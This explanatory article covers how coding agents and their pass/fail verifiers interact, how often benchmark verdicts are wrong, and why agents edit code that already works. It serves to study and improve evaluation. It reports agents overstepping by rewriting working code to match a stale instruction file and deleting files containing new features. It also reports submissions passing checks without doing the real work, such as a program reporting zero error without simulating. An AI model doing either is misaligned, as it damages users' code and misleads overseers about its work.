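# How AI coding agents respond to verifiers that return only pass or fail

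## How a coding agent and its verifier work together

A *coding agent* is a language model that reads, edits and runs code through tools, over many steps, to carry out a request such as fixing a bug. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. The model only produces text, so a program around it, the *harness*, gives it tools, runs the commands it writes, passes messages on and records the results. The *verifier* is whatever checks the agent's work. Most verifiers are sets of tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the result with an expected answer. The *verdict* is the result a verifier returns for one submission.

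Many verifiers return only a *bare verdict*, which is a "pass" or "fail" with no reason, test name or error text. Bare verdicts are easy to produce and count, but a "fail" can have several causes, some of them outside the code that the agent wrote.

Consider a Python project with a function that averages a list of numbers:

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

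For the list `[2, 4]` the function returns 3. For an empty list it divides by zero and crashes. A user asks for a fix: `average([])` should return 0. Two added lines are enough:

```python
def average(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

### From request to verdict

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a coding agent's basic cycle. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

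1. The harness sends the model the request and gives it access to the repository, meaning the project's files and their history.
2. The model asks to open the file and to run `average([])`. The harness does both and returns the error, `ZeroDivisionError`.
3. The model adds the two lines.
4. The model runs the project's existing tests, and perhaps writes a new one for the empty list. It receives the full output.
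5. The model submits, either through a special tool or by ending with a message that the bug is fixed.
6. The verifier runs its own tests on the submitted code and returns a verdict to the harness.
7. The harness accepts the change, asks the agent to try again, stops, or hands the case to a person.

*Escalation* means handing a case to a person, and either the agent or the harness can start it. A *repair round* is one more attempt by the agent after a fail verdict. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, use a minimal version of this arrangement. Their grader runs in a separate container and can access only the code history that the agent saved. In one setting, the agent is told that verification failed and gets a single repair round. A harness that allows more rounds needs a rule for ending them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) lists four grounds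 for stopping: a fixed limit on attempts, repeated identical failures, an infrastructure fault, and an exhausted budget.

The agent's own test runs in step 4 cannot replace the verifier, because a test the agent wrote may contain the same mistake as its code. Suppose the model guards against a missing list instead of an empty one. It writes `if numbers is None: return 0` and adds a test that `average(None)` equals 0. The test passes, but `average([])` still crashes. The agent's closing message is even weaker evidence that the code works. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. In its example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

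### Feedback, score and reward

A verifier's verdict can serve as feedback while the agent is still working. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a system in which the agent can call verifiers that format, build and test its changes. The agent can call a verifier, and sometimes must, without any information about what it does or how. The harness also runs all the relevant verifiers before it opens a pull request (a proposal to merge a change into a project), and doesn't open one if any verifier fails. Many of the verifiers also pick out the most relevant error messages and pass them on, so they return more than pass or fail.

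In an evaluation, the verifier usually gives its verdict after the agent has finished, and evaluators use it to compute a score. The agent may never see the verdict, in which case it can't react to it. Anthropic defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at a task. Because a model's output varies between runs, evaluators often run several trials of each task. The simplest score is the share of trials that pass.

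In reinforcement learning, the training program turns the verdict into a number called the reward, such as 1 for pass and 0 for fail, and adjusts the model so that behaviour that led to a higher reward becomes more likely. The same tests can supply both training rewards and benchmark scores. *SWE-Factory* (2025), for instance, presents an automated pipeline that builds test environments for training data and benchmarks.

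The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. Suppose the agent submits a correct fix and the verifier returns "fail". In an evaluation, the agent's score is one task too low, but the code doesn't change. If the agent receives the verdict as feedback, it may make an *unnecessary edit*, which is a change the request did not need, including any change to code that was already correct. If the verdict is used as a reward in training, it pushes the model away from a correct way of working, and this also affects how the model handles unrelated requests.

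### How hidden tests decide pass or fail

Much of the current practice follows SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the public history of 12 Python projects. They looked for merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. For each one, they ran the new tests before and after applying the rest of the change. They kept the task only if at least one test went from failing to passing and there were no installation or runtime errors. About 90,000 pull requests yielded 2,294 tasks.

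An agent working on such a task receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. After the agent submits a *patch*, its proposed set of changes, the harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the original code and should pass after the fix. *Pass-to-pass tests* pass on the original code and should still pass after the fix. They guard against a *regression*, which is a test that passed before a change and fails after it. The table shows one test from each group for the averaging function.

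| Hidden test | Original code | Correct fix | A function that always returns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `average([]) == 0` (fail-to-pass) | fail | pass | pass |
| `average([2, 4]) == 3` (pass-to-pass) | pass | pass | fail |

Without the second test, a function that returns 0 for every list would count as a solution. SWE-bench requires every test in both groups to pass and gives no partial credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and an attempt that yields no valid patch all count as unsuccessful.

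The tests are hidden because an agent that could read them might write code that works only for the inputs they use. But the agent then has only the request and the existing code to work out what the tests will accept, so Anthropic advises that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. Tests taken from old pull requests were not written with that in mind. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) notes that most of them exist to confirm that one particular fix works, not to accept every fix that works. It proposes judging such tests by whether they would accept every correct fix written by competent developers who know the repository and have read the request, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix.

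A verifier can produce a *false failure*, a verdict of fail on correct work, or a *false pass*, a verdict of pass on wrong work. The two tests in the table can allow a false pass. Suppose the agent handles the empty list properly but also replaces `/` with `//`, which in Python rounds the result down to a whole number. `average([2, 4])` still returns 3 and `average([])` returns 0, so both tests pass. But `average([1, 2])` now returns 1 instead of 1.5, and no test covers it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* lists such low-coverage tests, along with overly strict ones, among the main faults of a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

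### Four causes of the same "fail"

Suppose the verifier returns only "fail" for the empty-list task. The failure may have at least four causes, and they call for different responses.

The code may be wrong. If the agent submitted the version that checks for `None`, `average([])` still crashes and the verdict is correct. The agent should then start a repair round. It has a fair chance of fixing the code even without an error message, because the failing case is in the request and the agent can run it.

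The code may also be right, but the test requires a detail that the request never stated. The two-line fix returns the whole number 0. Perhaps the original developer returned `0.0`, a floating-point number, and wrote a test that checks the result's type as well as its value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a real case from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reported that a function ignored its `copy` argument. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with exact wording, which the developers had settled in a discussion that the agent could not read.

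Here the agent should leave its code unchanged, and the task's maintainer should compare the test with the request. If other parts of the program need a floating-point number, the maintainer should add that to the request and let the agent try again. Otherwise the test should accept either form of zero. Aggarwal and Hu warn that loosening a strict test can let wrong patches through, so the maintainer should also confirm that the revised test still rejects code with the original crash.

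A third possibility is a *flaky test*, one that passes and fails on the same code. Suppose the verifier calls `average` a million times and fails the submission if this takes longer than a second. The correct fix passes on a quiet machine but fails on a busy one. The right response is to rerun the same tests on exactly the same code. If the results differ, the agent's edit does not explain the difference, and someone has to repair the test or remove it from the verdict. The harness should keep every result, because rerunning the tests until one run passes and discarding the rest would also hide real bugs that appear only some of the time. An agent that keeps editing in response to a flaky test can make the code worse. Jarmak describes how faulty feedback can push successive revisions further from correct behaviour while the loop seems to be converging.

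Finally, the test runner, the program that executes the tests, may have crashed. If the machine ran out of memory before any test reached `average`, for example, the run produced no result about the code. The harness should restore the environment and repeat the run, without asking the agent to change anything and without using up a repair round. Jarmak recommends that an infrastructure failure should block acceptance of the work but not count as a failure of the work. However, the submitted code can itself cause a crash, for instance by filling the memory in an endless loop. Running the original code in the same environment helps to show whether the code or the environment caused the crash. If the original also crashes the runner, the new code is probably not the cause.

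A check is *inconclusive* when it gives no sound basis for either pass or fail. The crashed run is inconclusive, and so is a flaky test whose results contradict each other. An inconclusive check is not necessarily a false failure, which is a "fail" verdict on correct code. If the runner crashes while checking the faulty `None` version and the verifier returns "fail", the verdict is correct, but the run provided no evidence for it.

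An agent that receives only pass or fail cannot tell these cases apart, and only wrong code calls for an edit. The harness usually has more information. For example, pytest, a widely used test runner for Python, ends each run with an exit code. According to pytest's *Exit codes*, 0 means that all tests passed, 1 that the tests ran and some failed, 3 that an internal error occurred, 4 that the command was used incorrectly, and 5 that no tests were found. A harness that reports every code except 0 as "fail" discards these distinctions.

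| Cause | What the harness could record | Bare verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong code | Exit code 1; `ZeroDivisionError` from `average([])` | fail |
| Unstated detail | Exit code 1; correct value, rejected type | fail |
| Flaky test | Exit code 1; time limit exceeded; exit code 0 on a second run | fail |
| Crashed runner | Exit code 3 or another abnormal ending; no test results | fail |

The exit code distinguishes the crash from the other cases, and a second run can expose the flaky test. Distinguishing wrong code from an unstated requirement is harder, even with the error text. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A valid solution without this function fails with an import error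 before any test in the file runs. The error looks like a broken installation, but reinstalling the software or repeating the run would not fix it. To find the real cause, the agent would have to compare the test with the request, which it cannot do while the test is hidden.

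## How often a pass or fail verdict is wrong

Two rates describe a verifier's accuracy. The *false-failure rate* is the share of correct submissions that it fails, and the *false-pass rate* is the share of wrong submissions that it passes. Someone looking at a "fail" usually wants to know what share of "fail" verdicts are wrong, which depends on both rates and on how often the agent is right.

Most audits of coding benchmarks report the share of tasks with a faulty test or description, rather than any of these measures. That share can be far from the share of wrong verdicts. For example, the test that accepts only `0.0` from `average([])` fails the correct fix, but it also rightly fails the version that checks for `None`.

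### Tests that reject correct work

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had screened for faults in 2024. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

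In 49 of the 82, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need, as in the pylint case. In another 26, the tests checked for functionality that the description never mentioned. The remaining seven had other problems. One of the 26 comes from sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The original pull request fixed three issues in a function called `nthroot_mod`, and its tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the described issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

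The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks in the audit. A test that rejects correct work makes agents fail the task, so selecting tasks that agents often fail yields a disproportionate number of faulty tests. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 10 of them have tests that reject every correct solution. An agent fails those 10, and it also fails 10 of the other 90 because they are hard. An audit of the 20 failed tasks would find faulty tests in half of them, compared with 10% of the whole benchmark.

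Even if the other 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had no faults, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share is probably somewhat higher. Overly strict tests should be rarer among tasks that o3 solved consistently, because their tests accept at least o3's solutions. But a model can also pass an unfair test from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

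The audit also gives little information about false passes. Tests that check too little make a task easy to pass, so most tasks with such tests would be among the 362 that nobody reviewed.

The 2024 screening covered a much larger part of the original benchmark, 1,699 of its 2,294 tasks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers flagged 61.1% of those tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions, and that OpenAI discarded 68.3% in total. SWE-bench Verified was drawn from the remaining tasks, so each of the 82 faulty tasks had already passed a review by three engineers.

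People added missing context to SWE-Bench Pro's requests and revised its tests, partly to avoid false failures. When OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks, an automated filter flagged 286 of them based on the requests, the tests and earlier attempts by models. Coding agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement. This review counted 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their review counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. From these two results, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

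This percentage is a share of the whole public set, but it leaves out any faults the filter missed, because nobody examined the other 445 tasks in depth. "Broken" also includes both low-coverage tests, which can accept incorrect code, and overly strict tests, which can reject correct code. The engineers named low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the figure from the agent-assisted review was 4.1%.

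Models can also pass broken tasks. The best pass rate that OpenAI cites for the public set is 80.3%, which means the best model failed 19.7% of the tasks. If 27.4% to 34.1% of the tasks were broken, that model passed broken tasks amounting to at least about 8% to 14% of the set. Tests that check too little can explain some of these passes. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the task didn't state.

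*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a lower figure. One person audited the entire set and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Auditing the entire set avoids selecting tasks by their failures, but the estimate rests on one person's unreviewed judgement and counts only ambiguous requests and overly narrow tests.

Some tasks give unreliable results because of the environment they run in. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports scores on 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 did not run reliably on Epoch's infrastructure. Typical causes were incompatible software versions and tests that needed network access.

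### Wrong verdicts among recorded failures

Auditors can check how far to trust a "fail" by sampling failed runs instead of tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with 150 public runs, by agents that operate websites and desktop programs, that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models judged every run from its screenshots, actions and reasoning. Two groups of people then independently judged the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 of those on which they agreed.

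Dong and colleagues conclude that 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong, or 15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. The errors differ sharply between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the verifier checks | Failed runs | Verifier rejected correct work | Task was broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address, page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
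| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Records in a business database | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | Answer text against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Only the 16 runs in the fourth column count as false failures here. In one of them, a WebArena agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the verifier returned "fail". The seven broken tasks don't count because the agent had no way to do the work. One OSWorld task was to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. A verifier should report such a run as inconclusive. Without those seven, false failures make up 10.7% of the recorded failures.

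The groups are small, and the overall percentage depends on how many runs the auditors drew from each benchmark. The agents did not write code, so 10.7% is not an estimate for coding tasks. The results fit the idea that the error rate depends on the type of check. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts where the verifier looked up specific database records, but five wrong verdicts out of 23 where WebArena matched answers and page states.

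### Verifiers written for the purpose

Verifiers written from scratch have faults too. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, built 23 tasks in which agents either restore software that no longer runs or write an engineering program from its specification. They recorded 28 defects while building and auditing the hidden verifiers. Twenty-four caused false failures and two caused false passes. In 27 cases, the researchers had first blamed the model.

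Liu and colleagues found four verifier tolerances that were too tight for the specified method to meet. They found them by solving every case exactly as the agent's specification prescribed and measuring the remaining error. Running the reference solution through the verifier had not exposed the problem, because the reference answers and the grading formulas could share the same assumptions.

Other defects were found because several models gave the same "wrong" answer. Three models produced identical foreign-currency amounts that contradicted the reference, which used a scaling factor that the specification had never defined. Such agreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong. In another case, four submissions agreed and the reference was right, but the grading code was at fault because it measured the area of a shape by a different convention.

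The more serious of the two false-pass defects was in a fluid-dynamics task, where a 134-line program could get full marks without simulating any flow. The program evaluated formulas given in the specification and reported an error measure of zero. The verifier accepted that value instead of calculating the measure from the program's results.

These counts can't be turned into an error rate, because one defect can affect many verdicts or none. The ratio of 24 to two may also reflect how people look for defects. Researchers have more reason to check the verifier when a strong model unexpectedly fails a task than when it passes.

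A coding agent can also write the verifier. Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, a harness that has the agent write one from the task and the starting files, without a solution or the official tests. They then ran the generated verifiers on solutions of known quality, including the benchmark's reference solution for each task.

On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, Zhang and colleagues report that the verifiers generated by Veritas accepted 15 of 33 reference solutions (45%). Seven ordinary coding harnesses using the same model accepted fewer, between 30% and 42%. The researchers counted a missing verdict as an error, but Veritas returned no verdict on only seven of its 189 test submissions, so it must have rejected at least 11 of the reference solutions. It was much better at recognising bad work. It rejected 97% of the submissions in which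 the agent had done nothing, and 89% of those that the researchers had cut short or corrupted and the official tests rejected.

Zhang and colleagues tried 66 Terminal-Bench tasks but excluded half from the sample because the reference solution failed, gave no verdict or could not run in their environment. The result is still a reason for caution about generating tests automatically. In one case, the verifiers from two ordinary harnesses rejected the reference solution because they contained a guess at the exact answer.

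### Wrong work that passes

The official verifiers that Zhang and colleagues examined tended to err in the other direction, by passing faulty solutions. DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, has handwritten verifiers designed to accept any implementation with the requested functions, which should reduce false failures. Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from its reference patches. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still received full marks. In another benchmark, a verifier for a data-processing task compared only five totals, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

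In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for inadequate tests in SWE-bench. They had a language model write additional tests, then compared how the original fix and the agents' patches behaved on them. When the behavior differed, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite. One task asked for a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data in either of two columns. The original test removed values from both columns in the same rows, so a patch that crashed when only one column had gaps could pass.

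Across the two sets, Yu and colleagues identified 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had scored as passes. Some of the errors came from the parser, the program that reads test results from the log. For example, it misread test names that ran over more than one line. The patches came from agents of 2025 or earlier, so the count applies to the leaderboards of that time. The figure of 26 tasks is a minimum, because the method can expose a weak test only if some agent has submitted a wrong patch that passes it.

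A harness can produce false passes even when the test gives the right answer. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes such a fault on τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests by changing a database. The benchmark's scoring function runs the reference solution on the database to get the expected result, then leaves the database in that state. Chen's harness scored each run again after the session had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself.

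The harness recorded 4,194 database passes in 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, only 2,883 passed. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first. The benchmark's own runner does not have this problem because it uses the first score and never reads the altered database.

### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study comparing the SWE-bench grader with the judgement of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency between reviewers.

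The adjustment uses 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them on second review, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this correction, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the grader.

Maintainers also rejected patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and such patches may still work. Only patches that failed to solve the issue or broke other code count as false passes here, so the result doesn't mean that half of all passes are false. The models also had only one attempt, without the review comments a human contributor would normally get.

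For its main result, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch the grader failed. METR's reasons were that engineers had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, and that when maintainers separately checked 31 failed patches on 27 tasks, they found only one task (3.7%) where the grader had rejected a valid patch.

OpenAI's audit, published shortly before, weakens the first reason because it found 82 faulty tasks in the screened set. The second reason rests on very few cases, and one task in 27 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 18%. The maintainers also judged patches on more than correctness, so they could reject a failed patch that fixed the bug but was badly written. The check would not count that patch as a false failure.

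The two studies can still both be right. OpenAI counted faulty tasks in a group selected for failures, while METR checked whether particular failed patches deserved to pass, and a faulty task can fail a patch that is wrong anyway. METR's conclusion also doesn't depend heavily on the assumption that the grader never fails a good patch. If the grader failed 40% of a model's patches and maintainers would accept a tenth of those, the model's acceptance rate would rise by four points, or about six after the adjustment, which is well short of the 24-point gap. Someone designing a verifier, though, can't safely assume that it will produce no false failures.

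### How likely a "fail" is to be false

Bayes' rule relates a verifier's error rates to the share of its "fail" verdicts that fall on correct work. Suppose 70% of 1,000 submissions are correct, and the verifier fails 10% of the correct ones and passes 20% of the wrong ones. These figures are illustrative, because none of the studies above measured both error rates and the share of correct work on the same set of coding submissions.

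- Of the 700 correct submissions, the verifier fails 70.
- Of the 300 wrong submissions, it passes 60 and fails 240.
- It therefore returns "fail" 310 times, and 70 of those verdicts are false.

The share is 70/310, or about 23%. In general, if *c* is the share of correct submissions, *f* the false-failure rate and *p* the false-pass rate, then:

```text
share of "fail" verdicts that are false = c × f / (c × f + (1 − c) × (1 − p))
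```

The share of fail verdicts that are wrong rises as agents improve, even if the verifier doesn't change. Better agents submit more correct work, some of which the verifier fails by mistake, and less incorrect work that it should fail. In the following table, the two error rates stay fixed at 10% and 20%.

| Correct submissions | False "fail" verdicts per 1,000 submissions | Justified "fail" verdicts per 1,000 submissions | Share of "fail" verdicts that are false |
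|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 560 | 5% |
| 50% | 50 | 400 | 11% |
| 70% | 70 | 240 | 23% |
| 90% | 90 | 80 | 53% |
| 95% | 95 | 40 | 70% |

At these error rates, more than half of "fail" verdicts are false once about 89% of submissions are correct. A verifier that gave useful feedback to a weak agent can therefore be wrong most of the times it fails a strong agent's work.

The verifier's error rates may change with the agent. A better agent may guess more of the unstated requirements, which lowers the false-failure rate. If 90% of submissions are correct, cutting that rate from 10% to 5% reduces the share of "fail" verdicts that are wrong from 53% to 36%. But a better agent's mistakes may also be harder for tests to catch. If the false-failure rate stays at 10% and the verifier passes 40% of wrong submissions instead of 20%, the share rises from 53% to 60%, because the verifier correctly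 fails fewer submissions.

Repair rounds have a similar effect. Suppose that all 70 false failures among the 310 failed submissions in the first example come from tests that reject every correct solution. In each round, the agent fixes half of the wrong submissions that are still failing, and the verifier passes the fixed ones. The agent leaves the correct submissions alone, although a real agent might damage them with unnecessary edits. After one round, 120 wrong and 70 correct submissions are still failing, so 37% of the remaining "fail" verdicts are false. After two rounds, that share is 54%.

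## Why agents edit code that already works

An agent can make an unnecessary edit before a verifier returns any result. A request to fix a bug implies that the bug exists, which may no longer be true. Suppose a user reports that `average([])` crashes, and a developer fixes it that afternoon, but nobody closes the report. The next day, a harness passes the report to an agent. The agent should run `average([])`, get 0, and answer that the code needs no change.

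### Bug reports that arrive after the fix

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a benchmark built from such cases. The researchers took 200 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified and committed the developers' own fix to each project as the latest entry in its history. They gave the agent the original bug report and an environment where it could run the code. The right submission was an empty patch. The researchers ignored changes to tests, documentation and comments, and counted any other change to the code as an unnecessary edit.

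The tests covered five models, mostly in their makers' own harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex. Agents edited the already fixed code in 35% to 65% of runs, depending on the model and harness. More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest, a gap smaller than the margin of error.

The wording of the request had a much larger effect. Gloaguen and colleagues compared the bug report alone with three versions that added an instruction. They also built 150 partially fixed tasks by applying a weaker model's patch that had failed the hidden tests, so an agent that changes nothing leaves the bug in place.

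| Instruction | Edited fixed code: Sonnet 4.6 | Edited fixed code: GPT-5.4 mini | Left partial fix unchanged: Sonnet 4.6 | Left partial fix unchanged: GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Edit the codebase to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% | not tested | not tested |
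| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, report that and change nothing, otherwise fix it | 19.5% | 11.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Telling the models to reproduce the bug did not reduce unnecessary edits, and GPT-5.4 mini made more of them. Explicit permission to change nothing reduced them for both models. On ordinary tasks, where the bug was still present, both models solved about as many with this permission as without it.

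On partial fixes, the same permission made agents more likely to stop too early. The increase is clear for GPT-5.4 mini, but for Sonnet 4.6 the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Both models also did badly without the permission. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left correct code unchanged in 65% of runs and partially fixed code unchanged in 71%. The two sets contain different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the agent could tell correct code from a partial fix.

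Starting from a wrong patch also seems to have misled the agents. Sonnet 4.6 solved 27.3% of the 150 tasks when it started from the original code, but only 8.7% from the partial fix. But some of the unchanged "partial fixes" may have been correct, because choosing tasks where a patch had failed also favours tasks with faulty tests, as in OpenAI's audit.

Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran a smaller version of the experiment with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model made 50 runs, five on each of ten tasks whose fix was already in place. Depending on the model, 60% to 90% of runs ended with an edit. GPT-5 was the only model that often submitted an empty patch, doing so in 40% of its runs. Mehta counted every non-empty patch as an edit, while FixedBench excluded tests and documentation, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable. With only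 ten tasks, one unusual task can also shift a model's rate by up to ten percentage points.

Both experiments counted edits but did not report how often the edits broke the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives some idea of the possible damage. Agents worked on projects whose AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, no longer matched the code. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines. The projects' original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs when the researchers restored them. In one project, the agent had replaced a data type that the tests needed to import. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, and Codex stopped rewriting it when the researchers added one sentence that led agents to follow the code.

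### Pull requests with nothing to fix

A request can also suggest a fault without naming one, for example by asking an agent to review a change and fix any problems. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested this with 30 pull requests that each added a small feature to an open-source project. Twenty-five contained planted defects, mostly violations of the project's rules, and five were clean. Three Claude models worked on every pull request five times in Claude Code. The instruction was to review the changes against the project's conventions, fix any problems they introduced and keep the edits minimal. The agents could not compile code or run tests.

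On the clean pull requests, the agents usually changed something:

| Clean pull requests | Left alone | Edited code | Removed the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, working alone | 9 | 16 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5, working alone | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1, working alone | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| All three models, with the checker | 75 | 0 | 0 |

The last row comes from a second setup, in which the agent had to fix the findings of CodeAssure, a commercial checker that had each project's rules. CodeAssure found nothing actionable in the clean pull requests, and the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs. Outside feedback alone was not enough to prevent edits, since Haiku and Sonnet each edited the clean code in 12 of 15 runs when they received comments from GitHub Copilot's code review instead.

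These results suggest that an agent will stop when a source it relies on reports that nothing is left to do. But the two groups also had different instructions. One had to look for problems, while the other had to work through a list that turned out to be empty, so changing nothing was the obvious way to finish. Wynter notes that the study did not test both arrangements with the same review instruction, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the checker's result.

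Five clean pull requests are also too few to estimate with much precision how often the checker raises false alarms. A checker that wrongly flagged 45% of correct pull requests would still flag none out of five about one time in 20. The 75 runs repeat the same five cases, so they are not 75 independent tests. Wynter works for the company that makes the checker, and the same team built the checker and the program that scored the results.

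Using a pass as a signal to stop is risky because the checker can be wrong. One defective pull request left four calls to a function broken, but the checker reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, and the checker reported no remaining findings. Without the checker, Haiku repaired the defect in all five runs. An agent that stops at a correct pass will probably stop at a false one too, so a harness should use a pass to end the work only if the check covers everything requested.

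The check also has to confirm that the code still does what it did before. On the 25 defective pull requests, Fable working alone removed the new feature in 44 of 125 runs, often by deleting the file that contained the defect, which removed the working code along with the violation. With the checker, which also reported deleted files, Fable removed no features. When Wynter turned off the reporting of deleted files, Fable removed the feature in 17 runs. Pass-to-pass tests don't cover a newly added feature, so the feature needs its own test.

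### Unneeded code in successful patches

Over-editing is less severe when the bug is real and the agent fixes it. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, studied 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. Every task needed some change, so they asked how much of each patch was unnecessary.

The researchers divided each final patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines. They then undid one block at a time, left the rest of the patch in place, and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as needed if the tests failed without it and as unneeded if the tests still passed.

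Suppose an agent adds the guard for an empty list to `average` and, elsewhere in the function, a check that rejects text. The guard is needed because `average([])` crashes without it and the hidden test fails. The text check isn't needed to pass the tests, since both hidden tests still pass when it is removed, but it might still be useful to someone who calls the function with bad input.

On SWE-bench Verified, 11% of a patch's code blocks were unneeded on average. This average includes many patches with only one block, which count as fully needed by definition. Among patches with at least two blocks, the share was about 25%. On DeepSWE, whose tasks require much larger changes, the share was about 20% across all patches.

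Developers' patches did slightly worse than the agents' on the same measure: 14% of their code blocks on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded. That comparison depends on what the tests cover, so Goel and colleagues had a language model write small programs that compared the code's behaviour with and without each unneeded block. For about a third of the agents' unneeded blocks, the developer's patch behaved like the version with the block, which suggests that the block did something useful that no test covered.

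Counting those blocks as needed reduces the unneeded share to about 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers. However, this second measure uses the developer's patch as its standard, which favours developers, so the study doesn't settle whether agents or developers write more unneeded code.

In the comparison programs, 89% of the unneeded blocks changed what the code did, for example by raising or hiding an error on some nearby input. A reviewer therefore has to read them as carefully as the fix itself.

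Goel and colleagues also traced each block to the step that last changed it, and mostly used a language model to label that step's purpose. Steps that wrote the fix produced 83% of the unneeded code blocks, and later revisions of the fix another 11%. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks, about 4%, came from debugging steps, in which the agent explored the code, reproduced the bug or tried out an idea, so a harness that only cleaned up forgotten debugging code would remove very little.

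Fix steps produced about 86% of all code blocks, so their 83% share of the unneeded blocks does not mean they were unusually wasteful. Roughly a quarter of the blocks from fix steps were unneeded, compared with 40% of the few blocks that came from trying out an idea.

### Edits that leave no trace in the final patch

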